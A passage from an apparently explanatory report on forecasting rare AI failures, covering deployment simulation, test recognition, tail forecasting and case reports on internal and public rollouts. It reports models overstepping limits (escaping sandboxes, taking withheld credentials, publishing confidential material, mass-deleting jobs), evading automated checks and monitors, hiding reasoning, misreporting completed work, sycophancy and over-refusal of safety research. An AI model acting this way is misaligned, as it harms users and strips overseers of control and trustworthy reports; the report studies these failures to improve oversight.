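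OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 contains one case on average, and by the rule of three, finding no cases in a sample of that size rules out only rates above about 1 in 67,000. On a product with 100 million conversations a day, a failure with a rate of 1 in 200,000 could still happen about 500 times a day. The developer can measure rarer behaviours with a larger sample, but has to pay to generate and grade every extra reply.

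### Whether models recognise replayed traffic

If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, a low failure rate in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Replayed conversations should help, because real people wrote the requests.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 read full transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests, depending on the kind. The conventional tests had giveaways, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

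A second measure is how often the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) contains "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading the model. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of alignment tests. A third measure counts explicit statements that the model is in an alignment test. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

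In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. A new model has to continue replies that a different model wrote, and it might notice. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's prefixes, it reasoned that it was being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use. These rates don't include cases where the model noticed but didn't write it down.

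### Simulating tools for agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chatbot conversations. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session to read files, run commands and contact servers, and each result depends on the state of those systems at the time. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, and recreating every system as it was is often impossible.

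Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding agent, and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each. They used another language model to simulate the result of each tool call.

They gave the simulator as much help as they could. It had access to the original session, so any call that matched one in that session returned the same result. This also reproduced temporary faults such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. The simulator could run many commands for real on a copy of the code from the time of the session. It could also look up results from other sessions and had read-only access to network services.

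A judge model was shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the help, where 50% is chance. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, which also simulated the tools, so a stronger judge might still tell the continuations apart.

When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in the originals. This is an easier test than forecasting a new model's behaviour, because a new model may take a different path through the task, making the original session a less useful guide. For GPT-5.5, the simulation showed more misaligned behaviour in most categories.

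OpenAI has since made the method part of its release process, and Anthropic has also replayed a week of internal prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Astra still sometimes overreached, for example by using privileged access without clear approval.

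The 53% fall may partly reflect Astra revealing less in its reasoning. The graders judged misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes the testing organisation Apollo as writing that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra "do not provide substantial evidence", because the model so often recognised them as tests. Replaying real sessions should make the model less likely to recognise a test, but it doesn't make the model reveal more in its reasoning.

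In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) simulated the customers as well as the tools at Nubank, a large Brazilian digital bank, so that each customer could respond to what the agent had just said. Failure scores in simulation closely tracked those in real conversations across four versions of a customer-service agent that the bank had already deployed, though this is a small sample.

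The bank uses the simulation to choose candidates and leaves the final measurement to an A/B test. It screened 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations and deployed the best one to customers. The share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points. The bank reports that the simulation makes its cycle of development, screening and deployment 4.8 times faster. For this purpose, the simulation only has to rank the candidates correctly, which is much easier than predicting their failure rates.

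### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, in place of ChatGPT's private logs, which they can't replay. In 2023 and 2024, its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share what they wrote.

When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three of the GPT-5-series models, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to base a launch decision on.

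Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, studied five OpenAI models and found that the errors were more spread out, with 95% of the forecasts falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so forecasts from WildChat could still distinguish common failures from rare ones. WildChat messages also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the people who wrote them had never used a model that did this.

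Forecasts from WildChat were much worse for the six categories most related to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for misaligned behaviour as a whole. Worse forecasts in these categories are unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a greeting.

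Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts.

The same data can be used to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. For those models, the rankings from the two methods agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs dangerous behaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as poor instruction-following, in which case the agreement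 is little evidence about rare and serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and they acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models.

### Forecasting beyond the sample

All these methods count failures that occur in the sample, but Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast failures that don't. Their method starts from each query's chance of producing a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A developer can estimate this probability by running the query many times, or compute it directly from the model when looking for one specific output.

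Most queries have a negligible elicitation probability, and the danger comes from the few with high ones. As a developer collects more queries, the highest probability it has seen rises. If the rise is regular, the developer can extrapolate it to larger numbers of queries. In this invented example, the developer has tested 1,000 queries and extrapolated the last two rows.

| Riskiest share of queries | Lowest chance of a bad answer in that group |
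|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹), forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 3 (10⁻⁰·⁵), forecast |

The exponent halves with each row. If the developer had sent each of its 1,000 queries to the model once, it would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing a bad answer. If the pattern holds, 100,000 similar queries should produce about five bad answers, and the worst query will get a bad answer about a third of the time.

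The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that the scores have the shape called Gumbel. The share S of queries scoring above ψ then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

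ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the probability Q(n) that marks off the riskiest 1 in n queries gives a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). In the example k is about 0.3, which is what makes the exponent halve whenever n grows tenfold. In practice the researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

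They tested this mainly on requests that another model had written in bulk, asking for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The method also worked reasonably well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the researchers varied the system prompt.

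A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer deciding whether to release a model often needs to know only whether a failure will happen once a year or once an hour. The bigger worry is how far the fitted line can be extrapolated. A fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test, and the experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude because checking forecasts at a larger scale is too expensive. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and over that range a slight bend in the line would cause a large error in the forecast, although the researchers think that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation than they tested.

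The queries were also synthetic, and replayed traffic could supply more realistic ones. Jones and colleagues suggest using the method during a live deployment. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk, updating the line as traffic comes in.

### Finding examples of rare behaviour

A developer needs examples of a failure to write a grader for it or trace it to a training decision. A forecast that the failure will happen five times in 100,000 queries doesn't show what it looks like, and ordinary sampling produces examples slowly: if the model misbehaves with probability p, each example takes 1/p responses on average.

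Importance sampling is a shortcut that makes the behaviour more common, for instance with a system prompt that encourages it, and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose the altered model misbehaves half the time, and the original model is on average 5 million times less likely to produce each of those bad responses. The original failure rate is then one half divided by 5 million, or 1 in 10 million. Williams and colleagues propose a related correction for replay, in which the developer deliberately oversamples risky conversations. The weakness of importance sampling is that the estimate leaves out any form of the failure that the altered model never produces.

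In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how well such methods work. They used a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts, which gave them a billion responses in which to find genuine examples of rare behaviour. The behaviours were simple enough for a text search to detect, such as swearing or slipping into Chinese, and had probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. On 21 tasks, they compared each method's examples with the genuine ones to see whether the method's examples covered the full range of the behaviour and whether the original model might plausibly give them.

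No method matched the genuine distribution closely while using few resources. System prompts and similar tricks needed few resources, but they stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs, still far from that distribution. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples kept improving and caught up after about a million runs, but the developer must first find those examples. None of the more sophisticated training methods from earlier research clearly outperformed it.

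In one task, the small model is asked what "get sandbagged" means, and it very occasionally swears while explaining the phrase. With a system prompt chosen to elicit the swearing, it swore at the user and explained nothing. Those responses would mislead a developer studying them, because the model doesn't fail that way without the prompt.

Xun and colleagues found that the low-compute methods were just as unfaithful on two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method also did worse on two behaviours that are more serious and need a language model to detect, one of them encouraging a user to commit suicide, even though these were not especially rare. The rarest task in the benchmark is about 100 times more common than a 1-in-10-million failure. Fine-tuning on a failure that rare would need about 10 million ordinary responses for each genuine example.

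## Case reports: limited internal use before wider release

Forecasts from old traffic are least reliable when people find new uses for a new model. A developer can learn about these uses by having its own staff try the model first. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each described a case in which staff use exposed a kind of failure that the company's tests had missed, and the company changed the model's training while the model was still in limited use.

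### A 24-hour gate

Claude Mythos Preview is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, for defensive security work. The company announced it on 7 April 2026, but staff had been using early versions since 24 February.

With earlier models, staff could use a new version in coding agents as soon as it passed the tests that Anthropic runs during training. Mythos Preview improved so much in training that Anthropic worried about what a misaligned version might do inside the company's systems, so it limited access to a small testing group for 24 hours, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

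In one assessment, another AI model tested Mythos Preview in invented scenarios. Other assessments measured how well Mythos Preview could evade safeguards, checked whether it deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous abilities, and pressed it to steal its own weights. The team also replayed a week of real prompts from staff coding sessions, a method similar to but simpler than OpenAI's Deployment Simulation.

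The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning consistent aims that conflict with what the developer intended. The model refused to help steal weights even under pressure. But it sometimes made up steps and claimed to have completed them, and it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a side task without a monitor noticing. The team recommended going ahead, and research leaders lifted the block.

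The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use by staff. Anthropic gives three reasons why the gate missed it:

- The company was most worried about very long agent sessions, which its automated auditor finds hard to imitate. Many of the worst behaviours are also rare, so the team would have needed a large number of transcripts to see them.
- A small group of testers could not produce the variety of tasks that the whole company later gave the model.
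- The one-day window encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

More time and better simulation would help with some of this, but the lack of variety comes from restricting access. Anthropic did so because the model might be dangerous, but this excluded the people whose work would have shown how it could cause harm.

The replayed prompts probably had a similar weakness, because staff had written them for earlier models. Once staff found Mythos Preview reliable, they gave it broader work, often with more access and less supervision.

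### What staff use revealed

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. Typically, the model met an obstacle in a difficult task and did something drastic or forbidden to get past it. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. It published a colleague's internal code on a public site. It also obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in a few cases it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete users' tasks in these cases and had no hidden goal.

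The most striking episode in the system card came from a test rather than from staff use. A simulated user told the model to try to escape a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and send a message. The model got out, and a researcher learned of the escape from an email. The model also published details of its method online, which nobody had told it to do.

Anthropic also runs automated graders over stored staff sessions. The table shows how often the graders found four kinds of behaviour. The last column applies the earlier formula for a 95% chance of at least one case. Its figures are minimums because Anthropic reports only upper limits on the rates.

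| Behaviour | Rate in monitored internal use | Uses needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction | below 0.01% of completions | at least 30,000 |
| Clear dishonesty | below 0.0002% of completions | at least 1.5 million |
| Putting confidential material where outsiders could open it | below 0.0002% of completions | at least 1.5 million |
| Clear cover-ups | below one in a million coding transcripts | at least 3 million |

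A completion is one response from the model, and a long agent session contains many. If 20 testers had each run ten sessions of 100 completions during the gate, they would have produced 20,000 completions. That might have been enough to see an attempt to get round a restriction, but it would have been far too few to see the rarer behaviours.

The formula assumes that uses are independent, but these were not. The model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access it needed for the task, or when an outage or a bug blocked its work, so a single outage could produce a cluster of incidents. This pattern also let Anthropic make a good guess at the trigger, and testers could now recreate it on purpose.

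The low failure rates are also a poor measure of the danger. Every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, in tests of how the model chose to act. Anthropic still considered Mythos Preview the riskier model because it was more capable and staff trusted it with more.

### What the monitoring missed

The rates depend on how well the graders work and on which sessions they cover. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model, one grader checks most of the model's responses in the most common agent tools. Another checks a 25% sample of the actions in those tools and the prompts that led to them. Filters then remove most of the alerts, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week.

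Anthropic tested the grader that reads prompts on seven internal sessions already known to involve reckless behaviour or security risk. The version used during early deployment caught six of them, and its replacement caught five. Seven sessions are too few to show which version is better, but either would miss some incidents.

In two other incidents, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. A grader flagged both, but the later filters did not pass them on to researchers, probably because those filters focus on behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic must have learned of these incidents some other way, perhaps from staff who noticed that their jobs had disappeared. The graders were more useful for failures that are harder to notice, and found several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

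In general, staff are unusually good at detecting faults because they know the model's common mistakes and have reason to check its work. They can also report problems directly to the people who trained it. But Anthropic is less likely to investigate reports of rare failures with no clear path to serious harm. This is a sensible use of people's time, but it means the company detects some faults without ever attributing them to a cause. Anthropic has not measured how good its follow-up investigations are.

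### From incidents to retraining

Anthropic had seen related behaviour before staff received the model. During training, the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, where it used the access to download data that gave it a shortcut. This raised some concern, but the company could not tell how the behaviour would carry over to real work until staff use showed that the problem mattered outside training.

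The cause of Mythos Preview's recklessness was less certain. Anthropic believes an important cause was that training did not cover enough of the situations in which this kind of recklessness arises. It also suspects errors in how it built some of the training environments. These explanations are plausible, but they remain judgements. The company had stronger evidence about an earlier fault, in which a model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. It showed that certain stylistic features of the prompts were causing the refusals, then corrected an imbalance between the datasets responsible.

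To correct the behaviour, Anthropic added training environments that tempt the model to expand its own permissions, delete things carelessly or go beyond what the user asked, and penalise it for doing so. Some begin with the misbehaviour already under way, so that the model learns to disclose what has happened and avoid making it worse. The new environments give no reward for finishing the task. Such a reward could have taught the model to misbehave in ways that are harder to detect.

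A developer can also use an incident as a test, but it learns little from a pass if it trained the model on the test cases. To avoid this, Anthropic usually keeps three sets of data apart. It builds a simple evaluation that recreates the incident and uses it to compare possible fixes. It takes the training data for the fix from a different source. It keeps the monitoring and audits that found the problem out of both steps, so they can provide an independent check at the end.

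The company was stricter with Mythos Preview, developing the new environments without checking them against any evaluation and without copying the settings where staff had seen the failures. If later versions behave better in those settings, the model has learned something more general than how to handle the settings it was trained on.

Anthropic also built two evaluations for reckless behaviour. In the first, another model simulated a work environment in which the task was hard to finish without side effects, time was short and no human was available to help. The final Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases, and in another 0.5% it gave up too early or investigated too little. Both rates were lower than those of every earlier model.

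For the other evaluation, Anthropic collected real staff coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive. It cut each one just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose what to do next. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used. A model tends to look worse on sessions chosen because it misbehaved in them, so the result is better evidence of which model is safer than of how much safer it is. Even from these starting points, both models acted destructively less than half the time, so a developer has to replay an incident many times before concluding that the cause is fixed.

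Anthropic went through all five parts of the feedback delay in the six weeks between the first internal release and the announcement of the retrained model, though attribution was tentative and the correction incomplete. The most severe incidents all involved earlier versions, but staff still reported that the final version sometimes continued when it should have waited for a person. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that early internal use again revealed cases of the model interpreting users' permissions too liberally.

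### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar experience with the model whose internal use it paused. It had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and in July it described what had gone wrong in internal use.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it published a result on a public site although it was told to share it only inside the company. In another, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem it was working on. When an automated check blocked it, the model got around the check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable.

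Long tasks made these failures more likely. The model searched for a way out for about an hour before publishing the result, whereas earlier models had given up. An evaluation with only short tasks would have ended too early to show this.

The behavior was hard to detect with safeguards that evaluated one action at a time, but much easier to detect by reviewing the whole session. In the private solutions case, the model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the check. A model that had not disclosed this would have been harder to catch.

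OpenAI made several changes during the pause, including writing new evaluations based on the incidents. It found that models that improved on these evaluations also behaved more safely in real use. This is important evidence for the approach, because a model could easily learn to avoid only the past failures that a test is based on. However, OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement.

The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. It trained the model to remember them better, which helped it follow them for longer. Forgetting could explain why a model ignores an instruction from several hours earlier, but it does not explain the attempt to get private solutions, in which the model's reasoning mentioned the check it was evading.

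A new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it so that the user can review it and, if the alert was false, let the work continue. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, which seems to have been luck.

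OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards for several weeks. It does not report how many people had access, how many sessions they ran or how many incidents led to the pause. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate during those weeks. OpenAI was still adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often, and it would have to check after each adjustment that the monitor still caught the serious cases.

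### When the harm leaves the stage

The model's published result was a technique for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One of the six came from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, which found the submission and built on it while another company was testing the model on the same contest.

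This caused no harm because the technique only makes training more efficient. But OpenAI would have had just as much trouble recalling a password or a dangerous method. The earlier calculations were based on the assumption that a smaller stage limits harm because fewer people use the model. That assumption works for a chatbot that gives its user bad advice, but an agent with internet access can affect people who have never used it, possibly in a single session.

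A developer may also have to contain a model before staff begin using it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company paused training again after an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. Limiting staff access would not have prevented the September escape, because it happened in training.

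### How much staff use can reveal

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and centre control on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether to keep authorising a model. They point out that the 24-hour review missed the most concerning behaviour, and that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

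Both cases support the value of a monitored internal stage. A few weeks of staff use revealed a new kind of failure that a dozen assessments had missed, while the developers could still retrain the model before wider release. But staff found these failures only when they happened on real systems. That was tolerable when the damage was some lost evaluations and a published contest entry. Developers would still need tests good enough to catch irreversible failures beforehand. Anthropic plans to keep the gate and run more of its tests inside the agent tools that staff use.

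The incidents that staff found also don't show how many they missed. Anthropic once trained a model to insert flaws into code only after the model had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit failed to detect this behaviour. Ordinary staff use would not have triggered it either, because staff were not using models in that way, although they might start to when a new tool arrived. Automated monitoring does flag the behaviour when it occurs, so the delay in detecting it would come from waiting for it to occur.

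Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes how a testing partner noticed the new model reading files outside its sandbox. The partner investigated and found that Fable 5, which had been public since June, had used the same weakness. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity, but acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught this and other recent incidents, and that its automated audit still has limited coverage of very long tasks. Internal monitoring of the new model found attempts to get around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This is the same upper limit as for Mythos Preview, so it is unclear whether the true rate has risen or fallen.

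It is also unclear how closely staff use resembles public use. Neither Mythos Preview nor OpenAI's model was generally available when its developer described these incidents, so there were no public failure rates for comparison. A small pilot of Mythos Preview with outside partners produced no reports of serious alignment incidents, but it was probably too small to reveal failures this rare. Anthropic notes that internal use may be less varied and less adversarial than other tests. Its staff give agents long technical jobs, so they are much more likely to discover that a model deletes other people's work than to discover how it treats a lonely teenager or someone who wants praise for a bad business plan.

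## Case reports: updates rolled out to the public

A developer may only learn how an update treats people who want praise for a bad business plan by releasing it to the public, because such people are much more common among ChatGPT's users than on an AI company's staff. Developers normally try an update on a small share of users first. OpenAI did this with a GPT-4o update in April 2025, and the users in the trial liked it, but OpenAI soon withdrew the update for excessive flattery.

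### How a canary or A/B stage works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large online services, gives an example in which a faulty new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests. Only 1% of all requests fail, so the errors barely show on a graph of the whole service, but they are obvious when engineers plot the two versions separately.

On a chat product, it makes sense to assign each user, rather than each message, to a version. Users would be confused if the chatbot's manner changed halfway through a conversation, and some metrics, such as whether someone comes back the next day, can only be measured per user. Google also warns against replacing the old version completely and then comparing results from before and after the change.

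The developer's release schedule limits how long the stage can last. A company that releases every day can't give each version a week unless it runs several canaries at once, and Google strongly advises against that because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. The stage also has to last long enough to collect a representative mix of requests, and far longer to detect a rare failure.

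Google suggests judging a canary on no more than about a dozen metrics, chosen for how well they reflect problems that users would notice. Engineers set an acceptable range for each metric. The range should be strict enough to catch bad versions, but not so strict that good ones fail and people learn to ignore the alarms. The rollout continues if the canary's error rate is close to the old version's. If the rate is much higher, an automated system can pause the rollout and restore the old version, or call an engineer.

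Staged deployment works best when failures are easy to count. A failing web server returns an error code, but a chat model's terrible advice can be as well written as its other answers. OpenAI therefore looks at how people react. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Before the A/B test, OpenAI runs automated tests on fixed prompts, safety tests, and "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model. In the April case, people weighed the results and chose to launch, rather than relying on a preset score to decide.

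Developers also stage rollouts without randomising them. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model for everyone in May 2026, but gave enhanced personalisation first to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The enhanced personalisation began reaching free users on 9 June, according to an update to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). Staging limits how many people a fault can affect, but subscribers differ from free users in too many ways for a clean comparison.

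### The GPT-4o update, day by day

For the April 2025 update, OpenAI's engineers trained many candidate versions of GPT-4o and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The best performer was called HH internally. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

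The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy (a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty) and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

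OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, although its own published guidelines discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022. The testers therefore had no sycophancy score to weigh against the A/B results, and OpenAI decided to launch.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints began right away. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.

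On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported that chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying subscribers were still waiting. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

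The A/B test failed despite having enough data. The flattery was common, so the test users must have seen plenty of it. A larger or longer test on the same metrics would probably have made OpenAI more confident in HH. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A user might give each compliment a thumbs-up but eventually find the habit tiresome or stop trusting the praise.

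The test was not independent of the training either, because user ratings had helped both to train HH and to judge it. If a training signal rewards the wrong thing, the resulting model will tend to do well on a test that relies on the same signal.

After the full release, users also complained in their own words, which gave OpenAI information that a count of ratings can't. These complaints came from its most vocal users, who are not a random sample, and it is quite possible that most people still liked HH when the company withdrew it. OpenAI had to decide that flattery was bad for users even when they enjoyed it. The staff who had tried HH were in a position to make that judgement a week earlier. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) said the company's biggest miss was putting automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the views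 of these staff.

### Which change caused it?

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

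An invented example shows how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while signals based on users' approval score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If a share w of the total weight goes to approval, the scores are:

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once w, the weight on approval, exceeds 0.375. If two changes each move 20% of the weight to approval, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone (0.72 to 0.58), but the flattering answer scores higher after both (0.66 to 0.64).

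Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions, and ten changes would take 1,024. Removing one of the ten changes at a time from the finished bundle takes only ten extra versions, though each needs its own post-training. The developer also needs a metric that measures the fault. In April, OpenAI's A/B tests had no metric for sycophancy, so even testing every combination would not have identified the cause.

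### Did the fix last?

The rollback restored GG, a late-March version that was itself somewhat sycophantic. Altman said "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too flattering, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

An earlier warning came in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

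OpenAI promised a number of changes after the rollback:

- It would treat faults such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to what expert testers noticed.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

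OpenAI released the retrained correction with GPT-5 on 7 August, 15 weeks after HH. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the average score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy on live traffic, which it had not done in April. However, the improvement may be smaller for kinds of flattery that the score used in training does not capture.

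An update in October reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. But some users found GPT-5 cold. That month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the metrics that had favoured HH.

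Related faults have since reached the public. TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You and It Could Be Costing Your Business* (2026) reported that OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 in March 2026 to remove "teaser-style phrasing", such as cliffhangers that tempt the user to ask for more. Williams and colleagues found that emotional reliance also became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though it was still rare.

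Independent testing suggests that newer models still give way when a user keeps pushing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with a chatbot for up to 25 turns. On 100 questions containing a false assumption, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra failed 25% of the time within five turns and 65% of the time within 25 turns. On 2% of these questions, it didn't give the right answer to begin with. On 100 questions built on a stereotype, it never gave way within five turns but did so 20% of the time within 25 turns.

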